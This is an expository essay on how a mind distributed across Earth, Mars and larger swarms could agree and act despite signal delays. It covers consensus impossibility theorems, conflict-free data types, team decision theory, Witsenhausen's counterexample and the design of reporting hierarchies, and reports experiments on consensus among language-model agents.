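If messages can get lost for good, the generals can't even guarantee that when one attacks, the other eventually will. They can still make it very likely. If each messenger has an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, General A can send five messengers and attack, and the chance that none gets through is one in 100,000.

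### What failed nodes and broken links rule out

In a *consensus* problem, each node starts with a proposal, say 0 or 1, and all the working nodes have to settle on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one node might stop without warning. The proof depends on strict assumptions, so it doesn't rule out reliable agreement between distant computers in general. In the proof, every message to a working node arrives eventually and only once, but it may take any length of time, and nodes may run at any speed. The nodes have no synchronised clocks, can't tell a dead node from a slow one, and never make random choices.

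The proof concerns situations in which both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting situation must be like this. If every start led to only one outcome, we could turn a start that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1 by changing one node's proposal at a time, and at some point a single node's change would flip the outcome. But if that node stopped before sending anything, the others would have to decide without it. They would decide the same way whatever it had proposed, so its change could not flip the outcome.

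Unlucky timing can then keep the outcome open for ever. If it couldn't, there would be some point at which the outcome depended on which of two steps came first. But the order can't matter when the steps belong to different nodes, because both orders lead to the same result. Nor can it settle the outcome when they belong to the same node, because that node may stop responding and the others would have to decide without knowing which step it took. So there is always a way to deliver the next message that leaves both outcomes possible.

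The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that the nodes will decide. It doesn't imply that they will usually fail to decide or will make contradictory decisions. Fischer and colleagues wrote that they hadn't shown such problems to be unsolvable in practice. They suggested using more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out such assumptions. In one version, the network may delay or lose messages for a while, but from some unknown moment on it delivers them within a known time. Their procedures never produce two different decisions, even while messages are late or lost, and they reach a decision once messages have arrived on time for long enough. A system needs at least 2t + 1 nodes to tolerate t of them stopping. Since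 t nodes may have stopped, the rest must be able to decide without them. With only 2t nodes, two halves that couldn't exchange messages might make different decisions.

Nodes that send false messages are harder to cope with than nodes that stop working. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined a commander sending an order to his lieutenants, when any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if he is loyal. They assumed that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it and that a missing message can be detected, but that a traitor can misreport what another general said. Under these conditions, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

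Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other claims the commander ordered a retreat. The first can't tell whether his colleague is lying or the commander sent two different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant ordered to retreat has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. With four generals, the three lieutenants can compare the orders they received and follow the majority, which works whichever general is the traitor.

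If nobody can forge the generals' signatures and messages arrive reliably on time, the loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. Dwork and colleagues proved that when messages may be late for an unknown period, a system needs 3t + 1 nodes to cope with t liars, even with signatures. For a mind made of copies, the bigger worry is a shared flaw, which could make all the copies faulty at once, however many there were.

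Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, studied link failures instead. They considered a stored value that any node can read or change. The system is *consistent* if all operations appear to happen one at a time, so that any read after a change returns the new value or a later one. It is *available* if every working node eventually answers every request it receives. Gilbert and Lynch proved that no system can guarantee both if the network may lose any number of messages. Suppose the link between Earth and Mars fails, somebody changes the value on Earth, and somebody then reads it on Mars. The node on Mars must answer for the system to be available, but it has not received the change, so it returns the old value and the system is not consistent.

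If the nodes have clocks and message delays have a known limit, the system has to choose between consistency and availability only when messages get lost. Mars can ask Earth for the current value, wait for one round trip plus processing time, and return its old value only if no reply comes. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a system that limits how long old values can persist after the link recovers. Without clocks, a node can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so the system can't guarantee both consistency and availability even when no messages are lost.

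Their definition of availability has no deadline, so an answer after 44 minutes counts. Many requests can't wait that long. If Earth has to confirm a change and Mars has to answer a question before a signal can cross between them, the same argument applies even though the link is working.

### A vote between Earth and Mars

Suppose that a mind keeps its official record of decisions on three replicas, two on Earth and one on Mars, and that a decision becomes final when two of them accept it. This is the smallest system that can keep working when one replica stops responding. Assume that no replica sends false messages and that there are no competing proposals. If the two replicas on Earth are on opposite sides of the planet, a message and its reply take about 0.2 seconds over optical fibre.

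| Situation | Earth knows that the decision is final after | Mars knows after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth proposes | 0.2 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Mars proposes | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Earth proposes, but its other replica is down | 6 to 44 minutes | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Earth proposes, but the link to Mars is down | 0.2 seconds | when the link returns |

When the Mars replica proposes something, its own vote and that of the first Earth replica to accept make a majority. The decision is then final, but confirmation still has to travel back to Mars. The Mars replica can read its own copy of the record at once, but that copy may be out of date, and checking it takes a full round trip. If the link fails, the Earth replicas can still make final decisions, but the Mars replica can't.

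These times limit how many decisions can be made in a day when each depends on the last. Earth could make over 400,000, while Mars could make between about 33 and 240. Mars can send many independent proposals at once, but Earth may make conflicting decisions while they travel. Earth is therefore effectively in charge, even though each replica has one vote.

Moving one of Earth's replicas to Mars would reverse this. Requiring all three replicas to agree would treat the planets equally, but each planet would have to wait for the other, and the failure of any one replica would stop the voting. To cope with one lying replica, the mind would need at least four replicas and the agreement of three.

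### What can be done without waiting

Much of what a mind does doesn't require its nodes to vote. *Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) are ways of storing data that let nodes change their own copies freely and combine them later. *Complete CALM* (2026) describes the mathematical requirement, which is roughly that every update adds to the existing data and that any two versions have a single smallest version that includes both. The nodes then end up with the same data even if messages arrive in different orders or more than once.

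A set of observations that only grows is the simplest example, since Earth and Mars can merge their sets by keeping everything that is in either. A joint count of meteors takes slightly more care. Each planet's record has a separate tally for each planet, but a planet changes only its own tally. When they merge their records, they keep the larger number for each planet. If Earth's record is 5 for Earth and 3 for Mars, and Mars's record is 4 for Earth and 7 for Mars, the merged record is 5 for Earth and 7 for Mars, for a total of 12.

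The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies the tasks for which this sort of independence is possible. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) credits the theorem to Hellerstein and Alvaro. A task is *monotonic* if new information can add to its results but never requires withdrawing any. As *Keeping CALM* (2019) states the theorem, a program can run consistently on many nodes without coordination if and only if it is monotonic.

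A node working on a monotonic task can announce each result as soon as it has enough information, because nothing that arrives later will make the result wrong. On other tasks, a later message could force it to take back a result. To be safe, it has to know that no relevant message is still on its way, which it can find out only by coordinating with the other nodes.

*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* gives the example of garbage collection, in which a system deletes data that no node uses any more. A single node can show that an item is still in use, but showing that it is unused requires checking with every node, and a new use may appear during the check. A distributed mind would have the same difficulty with forgetting, since it couldn't safely delete the last copy of a memory until it knew that no distant part still relied on it.

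Parts of the mind can pool many of their beliefs even after long delays. Records of what a node saw and when, proofs of theorems, and counterexamples all remain valid when more information arrives. Parts can also pool independent pieces of evidence about a hypothesis, because the order in which they combine them doesn't affect the final probability. Each piece needs a unique label so that no part counts it twice. Pooling conclusions without the evidence behind them is riskier. If the parts on Earth and Mars are each 90% sure of something, their combined confidence should depend on whether they relied on the same evidence.

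A belief that something hasn't happened may already be false when a node asserts it. For example, a node may report that nobody has found a counterexample after a distant node has found one, whereas a true report that someone has found one stays true. The mind can still hold beliefs about what hasn't happened provisionally, but it shouldn't take an irreversible step based on one unless it could tolerate being wrong.

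Commitments that use up a shared resource do need coordination. Suppose Earth and Mars share a budget of 100 units of energy, and each sees 100 in its records and spends 70. When they merge their records, they will agree that they have spent 140, but they can't undo the overspending. The same problem can arise when they launch the only probe or promise the same machine to two projects.

The parts can often coordinate in advance. If they agree to give Earth 60 units of energy and Mars 40, each can spend its own share without asking, and they only have to communicate when one of them wants more. But one planet may run out while the other has energy to spare. The theorem doesn't help much with designing such arrangements because, as *Complete CALM* points out, earlier results on CALM show only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, not where it needs it or what the coordination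 has to achieve.

### Can language-model agents agree?

The procedures described so far work only if the honest nodes follow them exactly. Several recent experiments tested whether agents built on language models can reach agreement by exchanging messages.

*AgentsNet* (2025) tested groups of agents on five problems, including reaching consensus and electing a single leader, and scored ten models from 0 to 1 on each. Six models scored at least 0.92 on consensus, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.00, but Llama 4 Scout scored 0.67. Scores for electing a leader varied more, from 0.19 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Electing a leader is harder in one respect, because exactly one agent has to take a different role from the others. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

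Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had agents try to agree on a number none of them had reason to care about. In each round, every agent could message all the others. Across hundreds of simulations, the agents didn't agree reliably even when none was malicious, and larger groups did worse. When they failed, it was mostly because they ran out of time or their numbers stopped getting closer, and seldom because they settled on a corrupted value. These failures resemble the endless indecision that Fischer and colleagues proved possible, but they must have come from the agents themselves, because the simulated network worked in regular rounds without the unpredictable delays that the theorem assumes.

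*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar game in which 15 honest agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while malicious agents tried to stop them. The agents knew only the proposals from the previous round. By the two-thirds rule, 15 honest nodes that follow a suitable procedure can cope with up to seven malicious ones. Over 30 trials, agreement became steadily less likely as malicious agents were added, and it sometimes failed even within that limit.

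Part of the trouble may be that language-model agents keep changing their answers. In the proof by Fischer and colleagues, a node can't change its decision once it has made one. But *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. These revisions can improve the answers, but they make it hard to know when the group has finished.

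A builder can avoid much of this by separating the discussion from the vote. The agents can argue for as long as is useful, and then an ordinary program can record their votes and apply one of the proven procedures that databases already use. The experiments measured how well agents agree when they have to manage the process themselves, which a distributed superintelligence wouldn't have to do.

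## Acting together on old and unequal information

Voting can give separated nodes the same record, but they still have to act between votes. For example, nodes on Earth and Mars must keep running machines while messages travel between them. Even if all the nodes want the same outcome, each must choose its action from its own information, without seeing what the others are doing.

### Team problems

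The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to study this situation in the 1950s, with human organisations in mind. In a *team problem*, all nodes share one goal but hold different information. Suppose that X is the state of the world, and that two nodes observe Y₁ and Y₂, which are clues to X. Each node chooses its action by a rule, g₁ or g₂, that can depend only on what that node has observed. The team receives a single payoff R, which depends on the state and on both actions, and it wants the pair of rules with the highest average payoff:

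J(g₁, g₂) = E[R(X, g₁(Y₁), g₂(Y₂))]

E is the average over everything that may happen. The solution is a pair of rules rather than a pair of actions, because the value of one node's action depends on what the other would do in every situation it might face. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) point out in *Decentralized stochastic control* that the team can still plan centrally, by choosing all the rules before the system starts running.

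One way to search for good rules is to fix one node's rule, find the other's best response, then swap roles and repeat until neither node can improve the result alone. Mahajan and Mannan warn that such a "person-by-person optimal" plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint plan.

Most joint work takes many steps, and each action changes the situation for the next. The standard model of this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or DEC-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it for any number of agents. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the shared reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy assigns an action to every possible history of its observations,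 and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

### Central orders or local decisions

An invented example illustrates when a centre should leave a decision to a distant node. Suppose that a quantity at the node's site, such as the drift of a solar collector from its proper position, keeps 0.95 of its value from one step to the next, while random disturbances stop it from dying out. The centre knows the exact value, but its data are d steps old by the time its order takes effect. Its best estimate is the old value multiplied by 0.95^d. The relative error, meaning the average squared error as a share of the quantity's normal variance, is then

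1 − 0.95^(2d)

| Age of the centre's data (steps) | Relative error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.64 |

The local node has fresh data, but its cheap sensor leaves a relative error of 0.3. The centre therefore decides better while its data are at most three steps old, and the node decides better from four steps on. Since d covers both the data's trip to the centre and the order's trip back, the node does better once the one-way delay reaches two steps.

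The crossover depends on how fast the quantity changes. If the quantity keeps 99% of its value at each step, the node does better only from 18 steps onward. If it keeps half, the node does better from the first step. The same centre might therefore sensibly plan a node's orbit but let the node repair a leaking pipe itself.

The centre can also send its old data instead of an order. If the sensor's errors are independent of the disturbances, a node that combines its own reading with exact data from four steps ago has a relative error of about 0.19, lower than with either alone. *Distributed Output-Feedback LQG Control with Delayed Information Sharing* (2012) is a mathematical study of three players who share data with a delay, and its best rule has a similar form. Each player starts with the plan a central controller would make from data two steps old, which everyone has, then corrects it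 using the difference between newer readings and what the old data predicted.

### When old shared news beats fresh private news

Local decisions become riskier when several nodes' actions have to match. In another invented example, the world is in state A or B with equal probability, and two sites must each prepare for one of them before they can exchange messages. Each site reads the state correctly with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. Both sites also have the same old report, which is right with probability 0.6, independently of the readings. The team gains 1 if both sites are right, gains nothing if both are wrong, and loses m if they prepare for different states.

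If both sites act on their own fresh readings, they are both right with probability 0.64 and differ with probability 0.32, so their average payoff is 0.64 − 0.32m. If both follow the report, they never differ, and their average payoff is 0.6. Following the report is better when m exceeds 0.125, even though the report is older and less accurate. At m = 2, acting on the fresh readings gives an average payoff of zero.

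The example also contains the trap that Mahajan and Mannan describe. If one site follows the report while the other trusts its reading, they differ 44% of the time and the payoff is 0.48 − 0.44m, which is worse than if both followed the report or both trusted their readings. So when both sites trust their readings, neither can raise the payoff by switching alone, however large m is. At m = 10 they would average −2.56, but they would average 0.6 if both switched to following the report.

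If the sites could exchange their readings first, they would act on the readings when those matched and on the report when they didn't, for an average of 0.83. So when the penalty for a mismatch is more than 0.125, waiting for the exchange is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is less than about 0.23.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

A team with two possible states and one decision can compare its policies by hand, but the number of policies grows very quickly as the task gets longer. If a node makes one of two possible observations and chooses between two actions at each step, it has 2,046 possible observation histories over ten steps, and therefore 2²⁰⁴⁶, or about 10⁶¹⁶, possible policies.

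Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can solve every DEC-POMDP efficiently. The large number of possible plans doesn't prove this by itself, because a clever method might skip nearly all of them. They asked whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward within a number of steps smaller than the number of states. When a single decision-maker always sees the state, a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a single decision-maker with incomplete observations, the known exact methods take exponential time. For two or more agents with different observations, the problem is *NEXP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method exists for it, and any exact method most likely takes doubly exponential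 time in the worst case.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an n by n grid. Rules limit which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and the top left corner must hold a specified type.

In the team problem, two positions on the grid are picked at random. One agent learns only the first position and the other only the second, and each names a tile type for its position. They lose a point if they name different types for the same position, a forbidden pair for neighbouring positions, or the wrong type for the corner. If a valid tiling exists, both agents can memorise it and never lose a point. If they never lose a point for any pair of positions, their answers must agree everywhere and form a valid tiling. So anyone who could tell whether a perfect joint policy exists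 could also tell whether a valid tiling exists.

The problem is hard because a short description can specify a huge grid. Eighty coin flips are enough to pick two positions on a grid of about a million by a million, but the agents need an answer ready for each of its trillion positions. A single agent that saw both positions could name any two tiles that fit. Separate agents each see only one position, so their answers have to fit together for every pair of positions they might be given.

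A superintelligence can't overcome this theorem just by thinking faster, because the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem. However, the theorem covers only exact answers in the worst case. Many real tasks have structure that makes them easier, and a team may do well with a plan that is slightly worse than the best one.

### Actions that double as messages

Even a team with only two decisions can be surprisingly difficult if one member's action affects what the other observes. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem of this kind, which Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, state as follows. A quantity X₀ starts at a random value with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees it exactly and adds an amount U₁, which gives X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller sees X₁ only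 through random noise of standard deviation 1 and subtracts an amount U₂ at no cost. They want to minimise

k²E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²]

where k sets how expensive it is for the first controller to act. Both random values follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. In problems of this type, a single controller that remembers everything does best with a *linear* rule, which simply multiplies its estimate by a fixed number. Witsenhausen showed that this no longer holds when the two controllers have separate information.

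His example used σ = 5 and k = 0.2, for which the best pair of linear rules has an average penalty of about 0.96. If the first controller does almost nothing, noise causes errors in the second controller's correction. If the first cancels nearly the whole quantity itself, the penalty for that action is about as large as the penalty from those errors. The first controller can do better by moving the quantity to +5 if it started above zero and to −5 if it started below, which incurs an average penalty of about 0.40. The noise is almost never large enough to make +5 look like −5, so the second controller can identify the value and cancel it almost perfectly. The total penalty is less than half that of the best linear rules.

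By moving, the first controller therefore both changes the quantity and signals its new value to the second controller. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) uses the term "signaling incentive" for this incentive to choose actions that inform teammates. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) describes the move to one of two values as a deliberate use of such implicit communication. For suitable values of σ and k, such rules can beat the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

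Nobody has found the exact best rule for Witsenhausen's own numbers. Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when linear rules are best. Linear rules are always best if σ is at most a half. At σ = 5, their formula implies that linear rules are best only if k is at least about 1.98, almost ten times Witsenhausen's value. They also argue that when linear rules aren't best, no formula from a very broad family can describe the first controller's best rule exactly. If the proof is correct, it explains why decades of searching produced no neat formula. Simple rules may still come very close to the lowest possible cost.

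The engineer John Doyle questioned whether the problem matters in practice, because a designer could give the controllers a direct link. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, concede that linear rules are best if the link is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. Real links have none of these properties, and Grover and Sahai report that for any finite capacity, there are cases where signalling through actions still beats linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

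Delay matters mainly when the effects of actions spread faster than information does. *Optimal Decentralized Control with Asymmetric One-Step Delayed Information Sharing* (2013) cites a theorem by Ho and Chu, which guarantees that no rule does better than the best linear one if information is *partially nested*, meaning that whenever one node's action affects what another observes, the other also knows everything the first knew when it acted. Nodes that could send all their knowledge at light speed along with each action would meet this condition, since no physical effect travels faster than light. Long distances alone therefore needn't create Witsenhausen's difficulty, but links that are narrow, unreliable or slower than the effects of the actions can.

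### Planning from what everyone already knows

In *delayed sharing*, every node eventually learns everything the others observed and did, but s steps late. Each node then has a shared record that ends s steps ago, and private information from the steps since. Witsenhausen suggested that the nodes could replace the shared record with an estimate of the state at the time the record ends. Varaiya and Walrand refuted this for delays of more than one step. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) retells their counterexample, in which two team members act at different times within three steps and share information two steps late. Besides helping a node estimate the old state, the old data help it work out what its teammates have probably done since.

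*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) presents a method for using the shared record properly. Its introductory example has two nodes that both know one shared reading and each have one private reading. Each reading and action has two possible values. A node can face four combinations of readings, so it has 16 possible rules for choosing an action, and there are 256 pairs of rules to compare. But because both nodes know the shared reading, they can plan separately for each of its two values. For each value, a node needs only a rule for turning its private reading into an action. Each node has four such rules, which gives 16 pairs per value, or 32 comparisons in total instead of 256.

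For tasks with many steps, Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared record. At each step, the coordinator calculates the probability of each combination of current state and private news. It then gives each node a *prescription*, a table listing an action for every piece of private news the node might have. Each node looks up its own news in the table and takes the listed action. As more data enter the shared record, the coordinator updates its probabilities and issues new tables.

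The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because every node has the same record and can do the same calculation. Each node then knows how its teammates will turn news into actions, even though it doesn't know what their news is. Nayyar and colleagues proved that a team loses nothing by planning this way. The problem becomes one with a single decision-maker and incomplete observations, for which standard methods exist.

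The method works only if the shared record keeps everything that enters it and its contents are common knowledge. If one node thinks a message has reached everybody and another isn't sure, they may calculate different tables and take conflicting actions.

The number of possible tables also grows rapidly with the delay. With two possible observations and two possible actions per step, a node that remembers s private observations has 2^(2^s) possible tables. This gives 4 tables for a delay of one step, 256 for three steps and over four billion for five. As with the delay ratio, a mind can keep s small by making joint decisions less often. If Earth and Mars make one joint decision an hour, s is 1.

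### Acting on predictions

A node can also act on what it expects a message to contain, and correct any mistake when the message arrives. Cabrera, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Prosperity Internet*, call this "negative latency". It began in cloud gaming, where a server predicts the player's next input and draws the picture in advance. They also cite a grasping experiment in which a system inferred a person's intention from muscle activity and started to help up to 800 milliseconds before the movement reached its goal. They want to extend this lead to seconds, but their paper proposes a design and doesn't test it.

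Acting early is worthwhile only if the forecast is good enough. If a correct guess gains a node b and undoing a wrong one sets it back by c, the probability that the guess is right should be more than c/(b + c). When c is nine times b, the node needs to be over 90% sure. For actions that it can't undo, it may have to be practically certain.

Nodes can make one another easier to predict by sending their plans instead of their current state, as Cabrera and colleagues also propose for machines. If Mars announces at 11:00 that it will switch on a transmitter at noon, Earth knows in time. But Mars then has to keep to its plan even if it learns something at 11:50 that makes switching on the transmitter a bad idea, so nodes that announce their plans respond more slowly to news.

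### Do copies coordinate for free?

Copies of one program seem to be especially good at predicting one another. Griffiths (2020) observes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that machines can copy what one of them has learned to another, whereas people can't transfer the contents of their brains directly. A copy could then predict a distant copy by working out what it would itself do in the other's place.

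*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives such copies a way to choose. An updateless agent works out which policy, covering all the situations it might face, would have been best to adopt before it observed anything. It then does what that policy prescribes for its actual situation, rather than whatever looks best given what it has just observed. For copies that share a goal, this policy is the solution to their team problem, and each copy can calculate it without a designer. In the example with two sites and an old report, such copies would compare 0.64 − 0.32m with 0.6 and follow the report together whenever m exceeded 0.125. They wouldn't get stuck on the worse plan, because each treats its choice as a choice for both.

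Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should reason as if it were choosing for its twin, since its choice doesn't cause the twin's. The dispute matters little if the copies settle their policy before they separate and still have the same goals, but it matters more when something happens that the policy doesn't cover.

Copies that agree on how to choose can still fail to coordinate, most obviously when they receive different inputs. In the two-site example, sites running the same program act differently 32% of the time if each follows its own reading. They could avoid this by using only the information they both have, but Mahajan and Mannan point out that ignoring local information generally makes the team's result worse.

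Copies with the same data can also choose different plans if they have different amounts of computing time. Many planning programs keep improving their answer for as long as they run, so a busy copy with a second to plan may settle on one plan while an idle copy with a minute finds a better one. They can agree to stop after a fixed number of steps, but then the idle copy wastes most of its time. Simulating each other in full doesn't solve the problem either, because each copy would have to simulate the other's simulation of it, and neither would ever finish.

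Ties between equally good plans are a problem even for copies with the same data and the same time to think. In an example from Mahajan and Mannan, two devices share a radio channel, and a message gets through only if exactly one of them transmits. Identical devices with identical inputs and no source of randomness always do the same thing, so nothing gets through. If each device instead transmits independently with probability p, exactly one transmits with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. Similarly, if a large number of copies each pick one of an equal number of tasks at random, about 37% of the tasks get no copy.

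Copies that need to make different choices can do so easily if they have serial numbers. Odd-numbered devices can transmit in odd-numbered time slots, and copy 17 can take task 17. When the copies need to make the same choice, such as which of two equally good orbits to meet in, they need a fixed rule for breaking ties, like the alphabetical order that Lamport's clocks can use. The copies have to receive the numbers or the rule before they separate, or wait for a message that supplies them.

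## Hierarchies, federations and markets of minds

Numbered copies can divide up a list of tasks without exchanging messages, but somebody has to write the list, and new tasks keep arriving. A distributed mind therefore needs a permanent way to collect information and make decisions. In a *hierarchy*, reports go up through layers of managers and orders come down. In a *federation*, the nodes govern themselves and give only a few powers to the whole. In a *market*, nodes trade work for payment, and in a *shared workspace* they read and write a common record. A large system could use several of these at once.

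### Strong links inside, weak links between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon used "hierarchy" for any system whose parts consist of smaller parts, whether or not anybody gives orders. He observed that the links within a part are often much stronger than the links between parts, and called systems with this property *nearly decomposable*.

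His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

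Simon concluded that over short periods each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others, and that over long periods the others affect it only in aggregate, as the average temperature of one room affects the next. The clusters of a distributed mind with this structure could work alone for a while and then exchange summaries instead of everything they know.

Long delays between clusters guarantee only that they are independent in the short run. A message that took ten minutes to arrive may contain a new design that changes everything the recipient does from then on, so clusters can still influence each other in strong and specific ways over the long run. Simon noted that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, and he grouped people by who deals with whom rather than by distance. To limit long-run influence, a designer has to give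 each cluster work that depends mostly on its own data.

Even weak links can cause trouble. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that small differences can grow into large ones in non-linear systems, which makes it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. If a disturbance enters a cluster at a millionth of full strength and doubles at every step, it reaches full strength after 20 steps, so a summary that leaves it out is useful for less than 20 steps.

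Simon also argued that systems made of stable parts are much easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Counting every part added, including those later lost, gives a factor of about 2,000, since Tempus needs some 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170.

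A project that spans several planets is interrupted whenever a link fails, so its builders should likewise divide it into pieces that can survive a long loss of contact. The pieces may also outlast the whole. Simon pointed out that when Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the large units he had assembled it from.

### How many layers?

*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to act on the information it receives. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) explains that in the basic model, where all the data arrive at once, extra managers are useful because they can work in parallel. If new data keep arriving, extra managers also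 let the firm handle a faster flow.

An invented example shows how link delay affects such an organisation. Suppose that each of N nodes has one report, and the system needs a single result from all of them, such as a total. Every manager receives k reports, spends one time unit reading each, and sends one merged report upwards. Each report takes d time units to travel. Since the tree has about log_k N layers, the whole process takes about

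T = (k + d) × log_k N

For a million reports and no delay, merging is fastest when each manager handles about three reports (k ≈ 3), and it takes 38 time units. With a delay of 100 time units at each layer, the best k is about 38, and merging takes 524 time units, compared with 1,295 if k stayed at 3. Long delays favour flat trees because every extra layer adds another delay.

A real tree has a whole number of layers, which gives slightly different times:

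| Layers | Reports per manager | Time if d = 0 | Time if d = 100 | Time if d = 10,000 | Time if d = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 3 | 39 | 1,339 | 130,039 | 13,000,039 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 528 | 40,128 | 4,000,128 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 30,300 | 3,000,300 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 22,000 | 2,002,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1,010,000 | 2,000,000 |

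Flat trees also need fewer managers. The number is roughly N/(k − 1), which is about 500,000 for k = 3 and about 32,000 for k = 32.

The table assumes that all links are equally long, but a designer would normally put nearby nodes in the same branch. Suppose the million nodes occupy 1,000 sites, with a delay of 1 time unit inside each site and 10,000 between sites. Managers with four subordinates each can merge the reports at every site through five layers in 25 time units. A single centre can then collect the 1,000 site reports in another 11,000 units. The total is about half the 22,000 units that the best tree needs when every link is long. The best arrangement here is a deep, narrow tree inside each site and a flat one between sites.

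Another weakness of regular trees is that senior managers sit idle while junior ones read. In the fastest trees that Radner found, some managers report directly to a superior several levels up, which he called skip-level reporting. With eight reports and no delay, a regular tree in which each manager reads two items needs seven managers and six time units. Four managers could do the same work in four time units. Each first reads two reports, then two of them each read the result of one of the other two, and finally one of those two reads the other's combined result.

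Schulte found that this fast tree can also make better decisions than two regular trees. In the model, managers compare alternatives two at a time and sometimes pick the worse one.

These models suit totals and maximum values, because reports of them can be merged without getting longer. An argument or a design is harder to condense, so every manager has to leave something out, and the top may never learn the detail that mattered. Managers can also fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing, a report has an 88% chance of getting through 13 layers and a 96% chance of getting through four. If the top makes a mistake, its orders spread it to every branch.

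### Layers that think at different speeds

Curtis and colleagues suggest that a mind spread around a star or black hole would need several "rates of cognition". Fast controllers would sit near the energy collectors and radiators. Each ring of machines would have a few slower coordinators, and a global synchroniser would connect the rings if the mind wanted to act as one. The slow layers would gradually shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones, which would do most of the computing. They summarise the method as "map locally, reduce rarely", meaning that each node does as much as it can with what is nearby, and the mind combines results only when it has to.

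The workshop gave no timetable, but we can make an illustrative one by assuming that each layer of a swarm like Sandberg's Uranos allows ten round trips per decision, so that its members have time to report, object and confirm.

| Layer | Distance | Round trip | One decision every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local controllers | 300 km | 2 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Coordinators | 3 million km | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
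| Whole swarm | 200 million km | 22 minutes | 3.7 hours |

A local controller makes 660,000 decisions for every one the whole swarm makes, so the top layer can't direct individual actions. It can set energy budgets, priorities and safety limits that will still make sense several hours later. In a swarm one parsec from a black hole, a central synchroniser that followed the same rule would make only one decision every 65 years.

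### Could one centre run everything?

Genewein and colleagues think AI collectives might need far fewer layers than human organisations do. People exchange information slowly, so a large firm has to pass it through many managers. Copies of one AI system could communicate at very high bandwidth, so an AI chief executive might more or less literally talk to every employee. That bandwidth would let a centre gather information, plan and steer a large collective directly.

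Higher bandwidth and faster processors reduce the time needed to transmit and read a report, but not the signal's travel time. In the example with a million reports, a single centre beats a two-layer tree only if it can read about 998,000 reports in the time one signal takes to arrive. That requires reading 14 million reports a second if the signal comes from the far side of the Earth, but only about 750 a second if it comes from Mars at its farthest.

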